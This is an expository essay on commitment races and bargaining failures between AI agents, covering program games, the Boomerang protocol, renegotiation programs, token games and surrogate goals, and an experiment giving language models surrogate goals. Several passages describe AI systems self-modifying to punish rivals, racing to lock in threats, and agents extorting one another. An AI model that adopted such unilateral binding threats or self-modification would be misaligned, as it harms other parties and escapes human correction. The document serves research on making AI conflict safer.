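DiGiovanni and colleagues describe such outcomes as subjective equilibria. A subjective equilibrium is a set of programs and beliefs in which each program maximizes its owner's expected payoff, given the owner's beliefs about what the other will submit. Those beliefs may be wrong, so two stubborn schedulers can be in subjective equilibrium. They are not in Nash equilibrium, because either would switch after learning what the other had submitted.

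Subjective equilibrium rules out much less than Nash equilibrium. An owner with suitable beliefs could justify a wide range of programs, so the concept alone doesn't predict how often clashes will occur. DiGiovanni and colleagues use it to look for remedies, such as renegotiation, that owners would adopt under many beliefs.

Fearon's account doesn't allow for this kind of mistake. He follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs, so he attributes disagreements about who would win a war to private information. Clifton points out that Fearon also assumes states will coordinate on an efficient equilibrium if there is one. Two owners who know the same facts about the payoffs may still have different expectations about which program the other will write, because there is no efficient outcome that both obviously prefer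 to every other.

Beliefs can also prevent cooperation when the players want the same thing. Clifton adds an action to the prisoner's dilemma that hurts the other player more than defection does. An owner might fear that the other program would use this action against FairBot but only defect against a program that always defects. The owner might then submit "always defect", even though FairBot could have achieved mutual cooperation. Clifton considers this fear implausible, but assuming that the players are rational isn't enough to rule it out.

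Making the code more readable does not correct any of these beliefs in time. In the Scheduling Game, each stubborn program can read the other's code perfectly, but it has no instruction to act on what it reads, and its owner can no longer change it. Owners could avoid the clash by showing each other drafts, but each would then have reason to finalise a stubborn program first. Clifton concludes that even agents who could commit and disclose perfectly would still face this problem, because they sometimes have to commit without knowing what others have committed to.

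## Committing before the other side does

The owner of either stubborn scheduler could have avoided the clash by waiting to see what the other owner submitted, but waiting can lower an owner's payoff. Suppose each driver in Chicken can lock in "dare" at once or wait to see what the other has done, and two drivers who both wait agree to swerve. The choice between locking in and waiting then has the same payoffs as Chicken, so a driver does better by locking in whenever the other has less than a 1/6 chance of doing the same.

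In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes such contests among consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how the available options came about. Such an agent makes a threat whenever it expects the target to give in without retaliating. It also gives in to credible threats, even ones made to extract a concession. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies and cowards, and concludes that whichever commits first can largely dictate what the other does. Concern for reputation often prevents this, since giving in once may invite further demands, but it may not be enough when the stakes are very high.

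The race also makes agents commit too early. An agent about to bind itself permanently has good reason to learn more first, but the race gives it a reason to stop learning. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which makes a pot of money grow, or taking most of the pot, which ends the game. Both do better if they keep passing for a while, but each wants to stop one turn before the other. An agent that later becomes very capable may therefore have made its most important commitments when it knew little.

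One objection is that an AI system foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many similar arguments and be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes so but doesn't want to rely on it. Another objection is that people rarely get into costly fights over threats. He replies in part that AI systems could bind themselves more easily than people can. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* also raises this possibility. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and he doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome.

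### What counts as first

An agent commits first if it binds itself before learning what the other will do, and the other learns of this commitment before binding itself. People who work on the problem call this order logical time, as distinct from clock time. Each agent learns about the others along its own timeline, and at any point a consequentialist gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far.

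Suppose Alice is writing a program that will play Chicken against Bob's program in ten years. Bob hasn't started work, but Alice correctly predicts that he will submit "always dare". If she writes the best reply to that program, hers will swerve. She is second in logical time because her choice depended on his, even though she finished years before he did.

Thinking can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) points out that considering the other player's incentives is already a rough simulation of that player. The longer an agent thinks, the more likely it is to discover a commitment it would rather not have known about. This seems to favour agents that think less, but agents that reason alike can't all gain this way, because when one decides to think less, the others do too.

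An agent might instead refuse to look. One reader of Kokotajlo's post noted that throwing out the steering wheel is useless against a blindfolded driver. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is much like a commitment, because the blindfolded driver will act on prior expectations whatever the other does, and an opponent who sees the blindfold has to adapt. The drivers could then race to put on blindfolds.

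### Two standards of fairness

In Kokotajlo's main example of a disaster, two AI systems think about commitment races for a while and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. When they meet many years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

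The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions often agree, but not always. Suppose systems A and B are dividing 12 units, both get nothing without a deal, and B has no use for more than 6 units. The Nash solution gives each of them 6, since that maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain. That maximum is 12 for A and 6 for B, so each gets two-thirds of it, which is 8 for A and 4 for B.

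| | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 6 | 6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 8 | 4 |

Suppose A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and B to the Nash standard. A asks for 8 and B asks for 6. B punishes A for demanding more than 6, and A punishes B for demanding more than 4. Both would have preferred either split to punishing each other. If each had chosen the other's standard, A would have asked for 6 and B for 4, leaving 2 units unclaimed.

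Neither system is greedy by its own standard, so a commitment to be fair doesn't prevent the clash. A system could add an exception to its commitment for opponents whose standard is reasonable but hadn't occurred to it. Kokotajlo likes such conditional commitments, but notes that the system still has to decide which exceptions to allow. While thinking this through, it may find that some opponents will threaten it whatever it does. If it responds only to consequences, it will then make an exception for them too, which lets them win the race to commit first.

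Another suggestion is for agents to commit only to a procedure. When they meet, they would first agree on a description of their situation and then apply a bargaining rule to it. This would let them use everything they had learned since committing, but they would still have to agree on which bargaining rules were acceptable.

### Two demands for 60%

Two sides can clash even when they don't disagree about what is fair. Suppose two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in their demands before either learns of the other's. The demands then add up to 120%, and neither successor can lower its own.

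Locking in can still be a reasonable gamble. Suppose that if both systems lock in, their demands clash and they get nothing. If only one locks in, it gets 60% of the resource and the other gets 40%. If both wait, they split it equally. If each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will lock in during the delay, locking in gets 54% on average and waiting gets 49%. Locking in is better whenever that probability is below 1/5.

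One remedy is to demand 60% unless the other side has made an incompatible commitment. But an opponent that reads this condition can make the system back down by committing to a high demand. Each system therefore has a reason to leave the condition out, even though both would be safer if both included it.

### Whether capable agents would race

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. His graded rule for the ultimatum game does not depend on who committed first, so a greedy opponent gains nothing by committing earlier. He is also suspicious of any theory in which the agent with less computing power gets $9 out of $10.

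Kokotajlo agrees that agents worth calling rational would probably handle these cases well. By his definition, however, an agent that follows the graded rule isn't a consequentialist, because it turns down money because of how the demand arose. He worries about what developers will build. The standard accounts of rational choice, such as causal decision theory and the game theorist's best reply, are all consequentialist in his sense. A system might follow one of them because its developers chose it, or because the system picked it up early in its development. By the time the system could adopt something better, it might already have joined the race to commit.

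He also doubts that any simple rule from the known families of decision theories would do well among many agents that learn about each other and can modify themselves. Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has thought about the problem on and off since 2009. He doesn't know how to extend Yudkowsky's answer from one game to a general theory, and he considers it plausible that the best any agent can do is race as cleverly as possible. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged a structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve. He says he was describing properties a solution should have, not deriving one.

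One critic applied Yudkowsky's reasoning to the other side. If the opponent penalises agents more the further their idea of a fair share is from its own, their best reply is to adopt the opponent's idea. Yudkowsky answered that a sensible agent would refuse, so the opponent would gain nothing. The critic replied that refusing also harms the agent that refuses. An AI system that starts out believing most others will adapt to it has reason to be stubborn, and nobody has shown that such starting beliefs would be rare.

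Kokotajlo is fairly optimistic despite all this. Greedy commitments benefit an agent only if enough opponents give way, and among agents that resist exploitation they mostly lead to fights. He suggests that an AI system could put off thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it has found a good bargaining strategy. Meanwhile, it could keep learning about other things without falling behind in the race to commit.

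### Committing without looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (a 2025 forum post; ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that there is no real time pressure. An agent only has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too long for the other side to simulate. Until then, it can think as carefully as it likes, as long as it doesn't simulate the other agent.

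Two agents that do this might still make incompatible demands, so the post proposes a graded punishment. Each agent commits to a share of a pie without looking at the other's choice. If the shares add up to more than the whole, each agent destroys whatever the other holds beyond what its own demand left over. It then destroys a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand.

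If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47%. The same rule gives the following results for larger demands.

| Demands | Final shares | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% and 51% | 47% and 47% | 6% |
| 60% and 60% | 20% and 20% | 60% |
| 70% and 51% | 28% and 9% | 63% |

The further punishment is meant to discourage greed. If each agent destroyed only the excess, an agent facing a demand of 51% would keep 49% whether it asked for 51% or 70%. It might as well ask for 70%, in case the other side asked for only 30%. With the further punishment, every extra point it demands leaves it with one point less. Small misjudgements destroy little under this rule, but two demands for 60% destroy more than half the pie, and two demands for two-thirds destroy all of it.

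Within days, the author found what might be a fatal flaw in the argument about time pressure. Suppose some agents have made themselves unable to back down from an ultimatum, and others make an exception for them, but only for those that made the change without foreseeing the exception. The exception gets the others better results against these agents and, by its own terms, can't have encouraged any agent to become one. Because it seems harmless, reasonable agents might adopt it. But then an agent that makes itself inflexible without knowing that this will work still wins, and the race to commit first may resume. The author now defends only the weaker claim that graded punishment can stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

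### Updatelessness as a commitment

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Soto illustrates this with a fair coin. If it lands heads, someone asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the agent gets $1,000, provided it would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent gains nothing by paying the $100, but an updateless agent pays anyway.

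An updateless agent doesn't need to make separate commitments, because it already acts the way it would have wanted to commit to acting. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making many commitments at once, which gives agents a reason to do it as soon as possible. He resolved to become updateless a few years before he wrote the post, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it.

How well the policy works depends on the agent's initial beliefs. If two updateless agents start out believing that most drivers swerve, both will dare, even when they see the other car approaching. In Soto's view, every agent faces a trade-off between avoiding crashes and being safe from exploitation. It can avoid a crash by letting its actions depend on what it learns about an opponent, but the opponent can then exploit that dependence.

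Learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't help, because the decision would depend on everything the agent had learned, including what the opponent wanted it to know.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted, without having to avoid information. Soto agreed, but said the earlier self still has to choose which facts should affect which actions. Agents with different starting beliefs will choose differently, and their policies may clash.

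Greater intelligence may not help agents avoid these clashes. As an AI system gets better at Go, it finds it easier to beat a human but not to beat a copy of itself. Soto thinks avoiding clashes may be more like playing against a copy, because better reasoning helps agents find ways to coordinate but also ways to get a little more for themselves. He allows that coordination might improve faster, but says this would be an additional assumption.

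### Updateless agents that can change their minds

An agent may also commit without having thought of some possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when a new possibility occurs to it. A closed-minded agent keeps to its plan, while an open-minded one works out what probability it should have given the possibility at the start, and then follows the policy that would have been best at the start given that probability.

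In this example, a driver in a game of Chicken sees her opponent's move before choosing her own. A normal opponent predicts her policy perfectly and makes the best reply to it, while a crazy one always dares. With the payoffs used here, the driver has two sensible policies.

| The driver's policy | Against a normal opponent | Against a crazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 5 | −9 |
| Swerve if the opponent dares | 1 | 1 |

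The first policy is better on average if the probability that the opponent is crazy is below 2/7. (In the version by Macé and colleagues, which has different payoffs, the threshold is 1/10.)

Suppose the driver has never thought of crazy opponents. She plans to dare and expects the other driver to swerve, but the other driver dares. It now occurs to her that the opponent might be crazy, and she decides she should have given this a 40% probability from the start. Daring would then have had an average payoff of −0.6, so she swerves and gets 1 if she is open-minded, but dares and gets −9 if she is closed-minded.

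A normal opponent can exploit this by daring, because it foresees that she will then think of crazy opponents and swerve, which gives it 5. She could protect herself by refusing to revise her policy whenever revising would let opponents exploit her, but then she would crash into opponents that really are crazy. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always avoid both problems, and they prefer the version that can be exploited.

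Kokotajlo objected that this does not end the race, because agents can compete to influence which possibilities occur to each other. The defence of open-mindedness is that a driver who had known about crazy opponents from the start, and thought them common enough, would also have chosen to swerve, so she loses only an advantage that depended on her ignorance. However, Macé and colleagues acknowledge that an open-minded agent might want to make itself closed-minded if others responded better to closed-minded agents, for example because a closed-minded policy is easier to simulate.

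### A delay before commitments bind

A protocol called Boomerang tries to make hasty commitments less dangerous instead of preventing them. The idea is that a steering wheel thrown out of the window comes back once, and its owner can catch it. Agents would publish their commitments on a shared register with three main rules:

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, such as one minute.
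2. During the delay, its owner decides whether to withdraw it. The owner registers this decision in scrambled form and reveals it only after the delay is over.
3. The decision may depend on what another agent decides, but only if the other agent's commitment becomes binding first.

The scrambled form is a hash, which anyone can check against the original text but nobody can reverse. Secrecy matters because if a driver could prove early that she won't withdraw, drivers would start a new race to prove it first. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision too soon cancel the commitment.

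Suppose one driver in Chicken publishes "dare" after one second. The second driver hasn't seen this yet and publishes "dare" a second later. Without the delay they would crash, but with it both have most of a minute to see who was first. The second driver registers a decision to withdraw if the first doesn't, and the first registers a decision to keep her commitment. She dares and gets 5, and he swerves and gets 1.

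The second driver could still insist on daring and hope the first backs down. This is less tempting than in ordinary Chicken, because both know who published first, and only the second driver can make his decision depend on the other's. The drivers still race to publish first, but speed gains them nothing after that.

A fourth rule lets the drivers improve on a hasty result. The later driver may allow the earlier one to base her decision on a new commitment he makes. In the original example, the driver who dares gains 10, and the one who swerves hits a shrubbery and loses 20. The second driver offers to have both cars stop, declare the first driver the tougher one, and pay her 1. She gets 11 instead of 10, and he loses 1 instead of 20. With the payoffs used here, the drivers would gain nothing from such an offer, because their payoffs add up to 6 in every outcome except the crash.

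Boomerang needs a register that everyone trusts to record the order of commitments, such as a blockchain or an international body. Agents must also find it easier or more credible to commit there than anywhere else, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. One reader thought the first driver would prefer a commitment that binds at once. A defender of the protocol replied that the first driver loses nothing by using the register, since her commitment binds before the second driver's. But this reassures only a driver who expects to be first, so a driver who expects to be second has more reason to commit elsewhere.

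Agents could also cheat. A driver could announce her decision publicly and pay a trusted agent to register it in scrambled form. Other people would have good reason to believe the announcement, even though they could not prove that they knew her decision. Other drivers might insist on daring even when they were second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The protocol would be easier to introduce before anyone knew whom it would favour.

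Boomerang suits the clash between the two demands for 60%, because the system that committed slightly later could withdraw its demand and accept 40%. It would help less with the two systems that had different standards of fairness, because their commitments became binding long before they met. Boomerang also orders commitments by clock time, but an agent that predicts an opponent's stubbornness and gives way is second in logical time, even if the register shows that it published first.

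## Replacing the costs of a clash: renegotiation, token games and surrogate goals

Players who can't rule out a clash may still be able to make it less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off, no matter how they would have played the original. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022, in a paper on players who delegate a game to representatives.

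In Chicken, a safe improvement has to give at least 5 to a driver who would have got 5, and should give both drivers more than −9 if they would have crashed. The drivers can then accept it without agreeing on who would have yielded. An agreement to toss a coin doesn't qualify, because it leaves a driver who would have got 5 worse off.

### A program that renegotiates

DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements from programs that read each other's code. Each owner writes a default program, which can make any demand the owner likes, and a renegotiation rule, which names a replacement for each outcome of the base game. The replacement must be at least as good for both players as the original outcome, and the rule may leave some outcomes unchanged. The complete program works as follows:

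```
1  If the other program is also a renegotiation program:
2      Work out what the two default programs do against each other.
3      If both renegotiation rules name the same replacement:
4          Play your part in the replacement.
5      Otherwise:
6          Play your default program's action from line 2.
7  Otherwise:
8      Run your default program against the other program.
```

Line 1 checks the structure of the other program's text without running it, so two such programs don't simulate each other forever. Line 2 runs only the defaults.

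Suppose both drivers in Chicken use "always dare" as their default, and both rules replace a crash with mutual swerving. The defaults crash (line 2) and the rules agree (line 3), so both drivers swerve (line 4) and each gets 3 instead of −9.

Both drivers still demand 5. If the second driver's default is the yielder, which swerves when it proves that the other program dares, line 2 gives the first driver 5 and the second driver 1. That outcome is already efficient, so the rules don't change it. Renegotiation helps only when both sides have it. If the second driver submits a plain "always dare" with no renegotiation rule, the first driver's program goes to line 8 and dares, and they crash.

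An owner seems to lose nothing by attaching a renegotiation rule to a default program. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or names a different replacement, the outcome is the same as with the default alone. If it names the same replacement, the outcome is at least as good. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an owner never expects to do worse with the rule, provided that nobody punishes renegotiation. Under this condition, other programs treat a renegotiation program as they would treat its default, unless the two actually renegotiate.

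DiGiovanni and colleagues think it implausible that owners would punish a program for being willing to renegotiate when that willingness makes no difference to them. However, programs that check for an exact text can accidentally break the condition against such punishment. For example, the flexible program in the Scheduling Game would clash with a stubborn program with a renegotiation rule attached, because the text would no longer match.

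### When the owners want different replacements

The first driver may want to replace the crash with an outcome with payoffs 5 and 1, while the second wants 1 and 5. There is then no agreement at line 3, and they crash after all. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem, because the players have to agree on an improvement before they can benefit from it.

To reduce this problem, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program accept a whole set of replacements. The programs first work out the default outcome, as before, and then compare their sets. If the sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an outcome that is efficient within the overlap. If they don't overlap, the default outcome stands.

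The owners also have to use the same selection rule, but they have no reason to disagree about which one, because under any rule they can produce the same results by changing which outcomes their programs accept. Choosing a rule is therefore more like agreeing on a programming language than like bargaining.

A program may accept different sets of outcomes from different opponents. Suppose the second driver's program would replace a crash with either a payoff of 2 for the first driver and 0 for the second, or 1 for each. If the first driver's program accepts both, the selection rule might give the first driver 1 when 2 was available. The first driver's program can avoid this by accepting 1 for each only from opponents that offer it nothing better.

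### A floor under the payoffs

The main theorem of DiGiovanni and colleagues concerns each player's lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In Chicken, the efficient outcomes pay the two drivers 5 and 1, 3 and 3, or 1 and 5, so this minimum is 1 for each driver.

Suppose the owners choose programs that are best by their own beliefs, which may be wrong, and somebody ends up below the floor. By the theorem, each owner expects to do at least as well with an extended version of their program, and if everyone submits the extended version, everyone gets at least the floor. An owner might expect to do only equally well with the extended version, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an indifferent owner will choose to accept more outcomes.

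In Chicken, if the original programs would lead to a crash, the first driver's extended program also accepts any outcome that gives the other driver exactly 1 and its own driver at least 1. The second driver's program does the same with the roles swapped. The only added outcome that both programs accept gives each driver 1, so when both original programs dare, each driver now gets 1 instead of −9.

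The drivers can average 1 each by using a shared lottery in which both swerve with probability 5/6 and crash with probability 1/6. No other lottery over the outcomes of Chicken achieves this average with a lower chance of a crash, because every outcome except the crash has the same total payoff. The floor therefore reduces the probability of a crash from 1 to 1/6.

The first driver takes little risk by accepting these outcomes, since they give the second driver no more than that driver's worst efficient payoff. If the first driver's program also accepted 3 and 3, the second driver would have a reason to stop accepting 5 and 1. The theorem's second assumption about punishment is that the other program either ignores the extension or responds only by accepting some of the added outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open which realistic circumstances would violate this assumption.

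How much the theorem helps depends on the game.

| Game | Payoffs after a clash | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | −9, −9 | 1, 1 |
| Ultimatum | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Threat game | −1, −10 | 0, −4 |

It gives no protection in the ultimatum game, because a split that gives one side all 12 units and the other nothing is still efficient. In the threat game, a target that refuses to pay would lose 4 on average instead of 10, and it would also have lost 4 by paying.

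In 1991, the economist Matthew Rabin showed that players who talk before a game are guaranteed at least this floor in bargaining problems if they know each other's strategies, but not if they only have reasonable beliefs about them. Programs that read each other's code can extend the guarantee to players with mistaken beliefs.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the bound can't be improved, even if the programs renegotiate for many rounds and have to make some progress in each. For any margin above the floor, however small, some beliefs leave both players within it. Suppose each driver expects the other to make growing concessions and finally accept an outcome that gives the driver with this belief almost 5. Each then does best by conceding as little as possible in every round. If both do this, they end up only slightly above 1.

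### Softer crashes and bolder demands

A driver who knows that a crash will be less harmful has more reason to risk one. In ordinary Chicken, daring is the better choice only if the other driver dares with probability below 1/6. Now suppose both drivers know they will get 1 each if both dare. Daring then earns 1 against a driver who dares and 5 against one who swerves, while swerving earns 1 and 3, so daring is never worse. Two drivers who would have swerved and got 3 each might now both dare and get 1 each.

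The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it takes each owner's beliefs about the other's program as given. It shows that extending a program is worthwhile, but not whether owners make different demands when these devices exist.

The damage depends on which outcome replaces the crash. If both drivers swerve instead, both have reason to dare, but each still gets 3. The greater danger is that a driver who has become bolder meets a program that doesn't renegotiate, and gets −9.

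The threat game has a similar problem. If a failed threat leaves the threatener with 0 instead of −1, threatening is worthwhile if there is any chance of payment, whereas before the chance had to be above one in five. The target also has less reason to pay, since refusing now loses no more than paying.

### Chicken with Concede

Token games avoid this problem by improving the other outcomes along with the crash, so the incentive to dare stays the same. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, define a token game as one in which players announce moves that mean nothing in themselves, after committing to act in the real game according to the result.

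In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with Chicken with Concede, in which the second driver has a third action.

| | Second dares | Second swerves | Second concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| First swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second driver would never choose to concede, because swerving always gives that driver more. But the drivers' combined payoff is 8 if the second driver concedes, compared with 6 for any other outcome except the crash. If the first driver can pay the second, both can benefit.

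Before the game, the drivers agree that each will privately write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. They then reveal the papers together and carry out the matching instruction:

| First and second write | What the drivers do | Resulting payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, swerve | First dares, second concedes, first pays 3 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | First swerves, second concedes, first pays 5 | 3, 5 |
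| Swerve, swerve | First swerves, second concedes, first pays 4 | 4, 4 |
| Dare, dare | Both swerve with probability 7/12, otherwise crash | −2, −2 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so 5 stays at 5, 3 becomes 4, 1 becomes 3 and −9 becomes −2. Each outcome is at least as good for both drivers as the one it replaces, so they don't need to agree on how they would have played.

The choice between daring and swerving is also unchanged, because all the gains and losses have halved. Writing "dare" gains 1 if the other driver writes "swerve" and loses 5 if the other writes "dare", so it is worthwhile only if the other driver writes "dare" with probability below 1/6, as in ordinary Chicken.

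This assumes that players never use an action that is always worse for them than another, and that they play two games alike if the payoffs differ only in scale and starting point. An expected-utility maximiser has no reason to do otherwise, given the same beliefs about the other player. But a driver who reacts to the smaller crash rather than the odds might still become bolder.

The agreement also shows why a token game can't simply remove the penalty for a crash. If the drivers replaced −9 with a good payoff and changed nothing else, "dare" would become the better choice for both, and the token game would no longer be the same contest.

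### Why ordinary Chicken needs an outsider

Payments can't produce a safe Pareto improvement in ordinary Chicken. All three outcomes without a crash already have the highest possible total, so making one driver better off in any of them would make the other worse off. The payoffs 1, 3 and 5 therefore have to stay the same. Any change of scale or starting point would alter at least two of those three payoffs, so the −9 has to stay the same too.

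Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by having the drivers sell a contract to someone outside the game. The drivers commit that if both write "dare", they will both swerve and pay the contract's holder 12 each. Each driver earns 3 from swerving, so each ends up with −9, the same as in a crash. In every other case, they play what they wrote and the holder gets nothing.

The outsider pays the drivers for this contract in advance. If the outsider expects each driver to write "dare" with probability 1/6, the contract is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit. If the drivers split that amount equally, each gains one-third whatever happens. Both drivers would still rather avoid writing "dare" together, but if they do, nobody crashes and the money that a crash would have destroyed goes to the outsider.

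The sale must not affect the contest. The drivers must not commit to daring before the sale, because that would raise the price, and the outsider must not be able to influence what the drivers write. The drivers must also learn nothing about each other from the price, which they can ensure by keeping the payment hidden until after the game. The outsider may lose money on the bet. If no outsider will take it, two pairs of players in separate games can swap contracts.

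### How often improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often different methods produce a safe Pareto improvement in two-player games with random payoffs. They generated 50,000 games of each size, from three to nine actions per player, and drew every payoff from between 0 and 1. The table gives the share of games in which each method succeeded.

| Method | Share of games |
|---|---|
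| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% |
| Giving representatives different goals, as in the 2022 paper | 6.4% |
| Token game | 9.0% |
| Token game with promises to destroy one's own payoff | 10.6% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% |

Promising to destroy some of one's own payoff can help because the new payoffs must all fit the same scale, and the best available outcome sometimes gives a player too much. But in any two-player game where such a promise is necessary, only one player benefits.

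Payments make by far the largest difference, but most of the improvements they add are one-sided. In 33% of all games, token games with payments could strictly benefit only one player. The other player neither gains nor loses by agreeing, and so has no strong reason to take part.

The selection problem also remains. Among the games where both players could gain, they preferred different improvements about 63% of the time with payments, about 39% with plain token games and only about 3% with the 2022 method. Having more ways to share a gain gives the players more to disagree about. If they can't agree on an improvement, though, they still have the original game, which is less serious than failing to agree in Chicken.

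These percentages don't predict how often such methods would help in actual conflicts, because the payoffs in those conflicts aren't random. Ordinary Chicken, the standard model of a clash between two demands, is one of the games where payments alone achieve nothing.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Token games don't require anyone to read a program. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* studies commitments that are verifiable ex post, meaning the other players or an outside observer can tell from the play whether someone broke them. Courts, contracts or the loss of reputation can then enforce the agreement. Enforcement matters in Chicken with Concede because the second driver would rather swerve than concede once the papers are on the table.

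The method in the 2022 paper is harder to verify. The players give their representatives new goals and let them decide how to play, so each player needs evidence about how the other's representative makes decisions. Getting this evidence may be possible when the representative is a program, but it is much harder when the representative is a person. In a token game, people can play for themselves and keep their own goals.

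Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of two countries disputing a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the disputed part or the whole seaway, either by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both claim the disputed part and only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they fight and get −10 each. If both make announcements, they share control and get 2 each.

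Neither country would claim the whole seaway on its own initiative, because claiming only the disputed part by the same means is always better for it. But if both claim the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, their payoffs are 8 and −1. This raises the total from 5 to 7, so a lottery over who sends the navy can give them average payoffs of 5 and 2 without any payment.

The token game multiplies every original payoff by 0.6 and adds 2. The winner still gets 5, the loser gets 2 instead of 0, and shared control gives each country 3.2. A lottery worth −4 to each country replaces war, though the paper lists −5.5, which doesn't fit its own rule. The countries need a source of randomness that neither can rig, such as cryptographic coin tosses.

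If players can prove what they would have done by default, they can commit to replacing any inefficient outcome with a better one, including the crash in ordinary Chicken. Renegotiation programs work this way, because each can read the other's default program. But this again gives owners a reason to choose bolder defaults, since they know that others will replace a crash.

### Surrogate goals

A target of extortion can also limit the damage by using a surrogate goal, an idea Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017. An owner makes an AI agent care about preventing something harmless to the owner as much as it cares about preventing real harm, so a threatener can threaten the harmless thing instead. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about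 Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. If Bob's agent cares just as much about preventing Alice from burning $100, she can threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses her demand and she carries out that threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

In the threat game, suppose the threatener can burn 1 unit instead of spending it to do harm, and the target's program pays half the time in response to either threat. The threatener averages 1.5 with either threat. The target's owner loses an average of 7 under the original threat but only 2 under the surrogate threat. The owner still loses 4 whenever the program pays, so a surrogate goal removes the harm from failed threats but doesn't prevent extortion.

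Burning money does the owner no harm, so the owner would prefer a program that pretends to care about it but always refuses the demand. A threatener who suspected this would go back to threatening real harm. A surrogate goal therefore works only if the threatener trusts the program to respond to both threats in the same way. In a program game, the threatener can check this in the code.

A threatener may also ignore the surrogate. If the program treats both threats alike, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The owner can give it one by making the program slightly less willing to give in to real threats. Suppose the program gives in 50% of the time when the threatener threatens to burn money and 45% of the time when it threatens harm. The threatener then averages 1.5 from the surrogate threat and 1.25 from the real one, so it should choose the surrogate.

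But some threateners may not notice or understand the surrogate goal. Against them, the less willing program loses 7.3 on average instead of 7. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this drawback and choose to study programs that respond to both threats equally. The owner of such a program is no worse off than before if a threatener ignores the surrogate.

The owner can adopt a surrogate goal without the threatener's agreement, so the two sides don't have to choose an improvement together. The owner also doesn't have to judge how strong the threatener's bargaining position is, as they would when offering a fixed sum to be left alone. Unlike a policy of refusing all threats, a surrogate goal takes nothing away from the threatener, so the threatener has no reason to resist it.

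A surrogate goal can still encourage threats if the harmless action is easier to carry out than the real harm. To prevent this, the threatener must lose as much by carrying out the surrogate threat as by carrying out the real one, including any legal risk or damage to their reputation. Suppose that a threatener who harms the target loses 1 unit and also runs a risk of prosecution equivalent to losing another unit, while one who burns money loses only 1. A real threat is then profitable only if the target pays more than a third of the time, but a surrogate threat is profitable if the target pays more than a fifth of the time.

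### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could give language models a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The model has to decide whether to give in.

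They compared four methods:

- **Simple prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to respond to the surrogate threat as it would to the ordinary one.
- **Three steps.** The model first decides whether the text contains a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrites the threat as an ordinary one. It then responds to the rewritten text.
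- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three-step method runs each step in a separate conversation, so the model that makes the final decision never sees the surrogate threat. Otherwise, it might identify the threat as harmless and refuse. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model's decision must match its response to an ordinary threat.

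Oesterheld and colleagues mainly measured how closely the chance of giving in to a surrogate threat matched the chance of giving in to the ordinary threat before the change. They estimated each chance from 20 sampled responses per scenario, then averaged the squared differences over the scenarios. An average of 0.001 would correspond to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points.

Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses best, the three-step method came a close second, and simple prompting did much worse. This order was the same for all the language models. Training a model on its own responses also worked better than training it on responses from the more powerful GPT-4, even though the training examples never mentioned surrogate goals.

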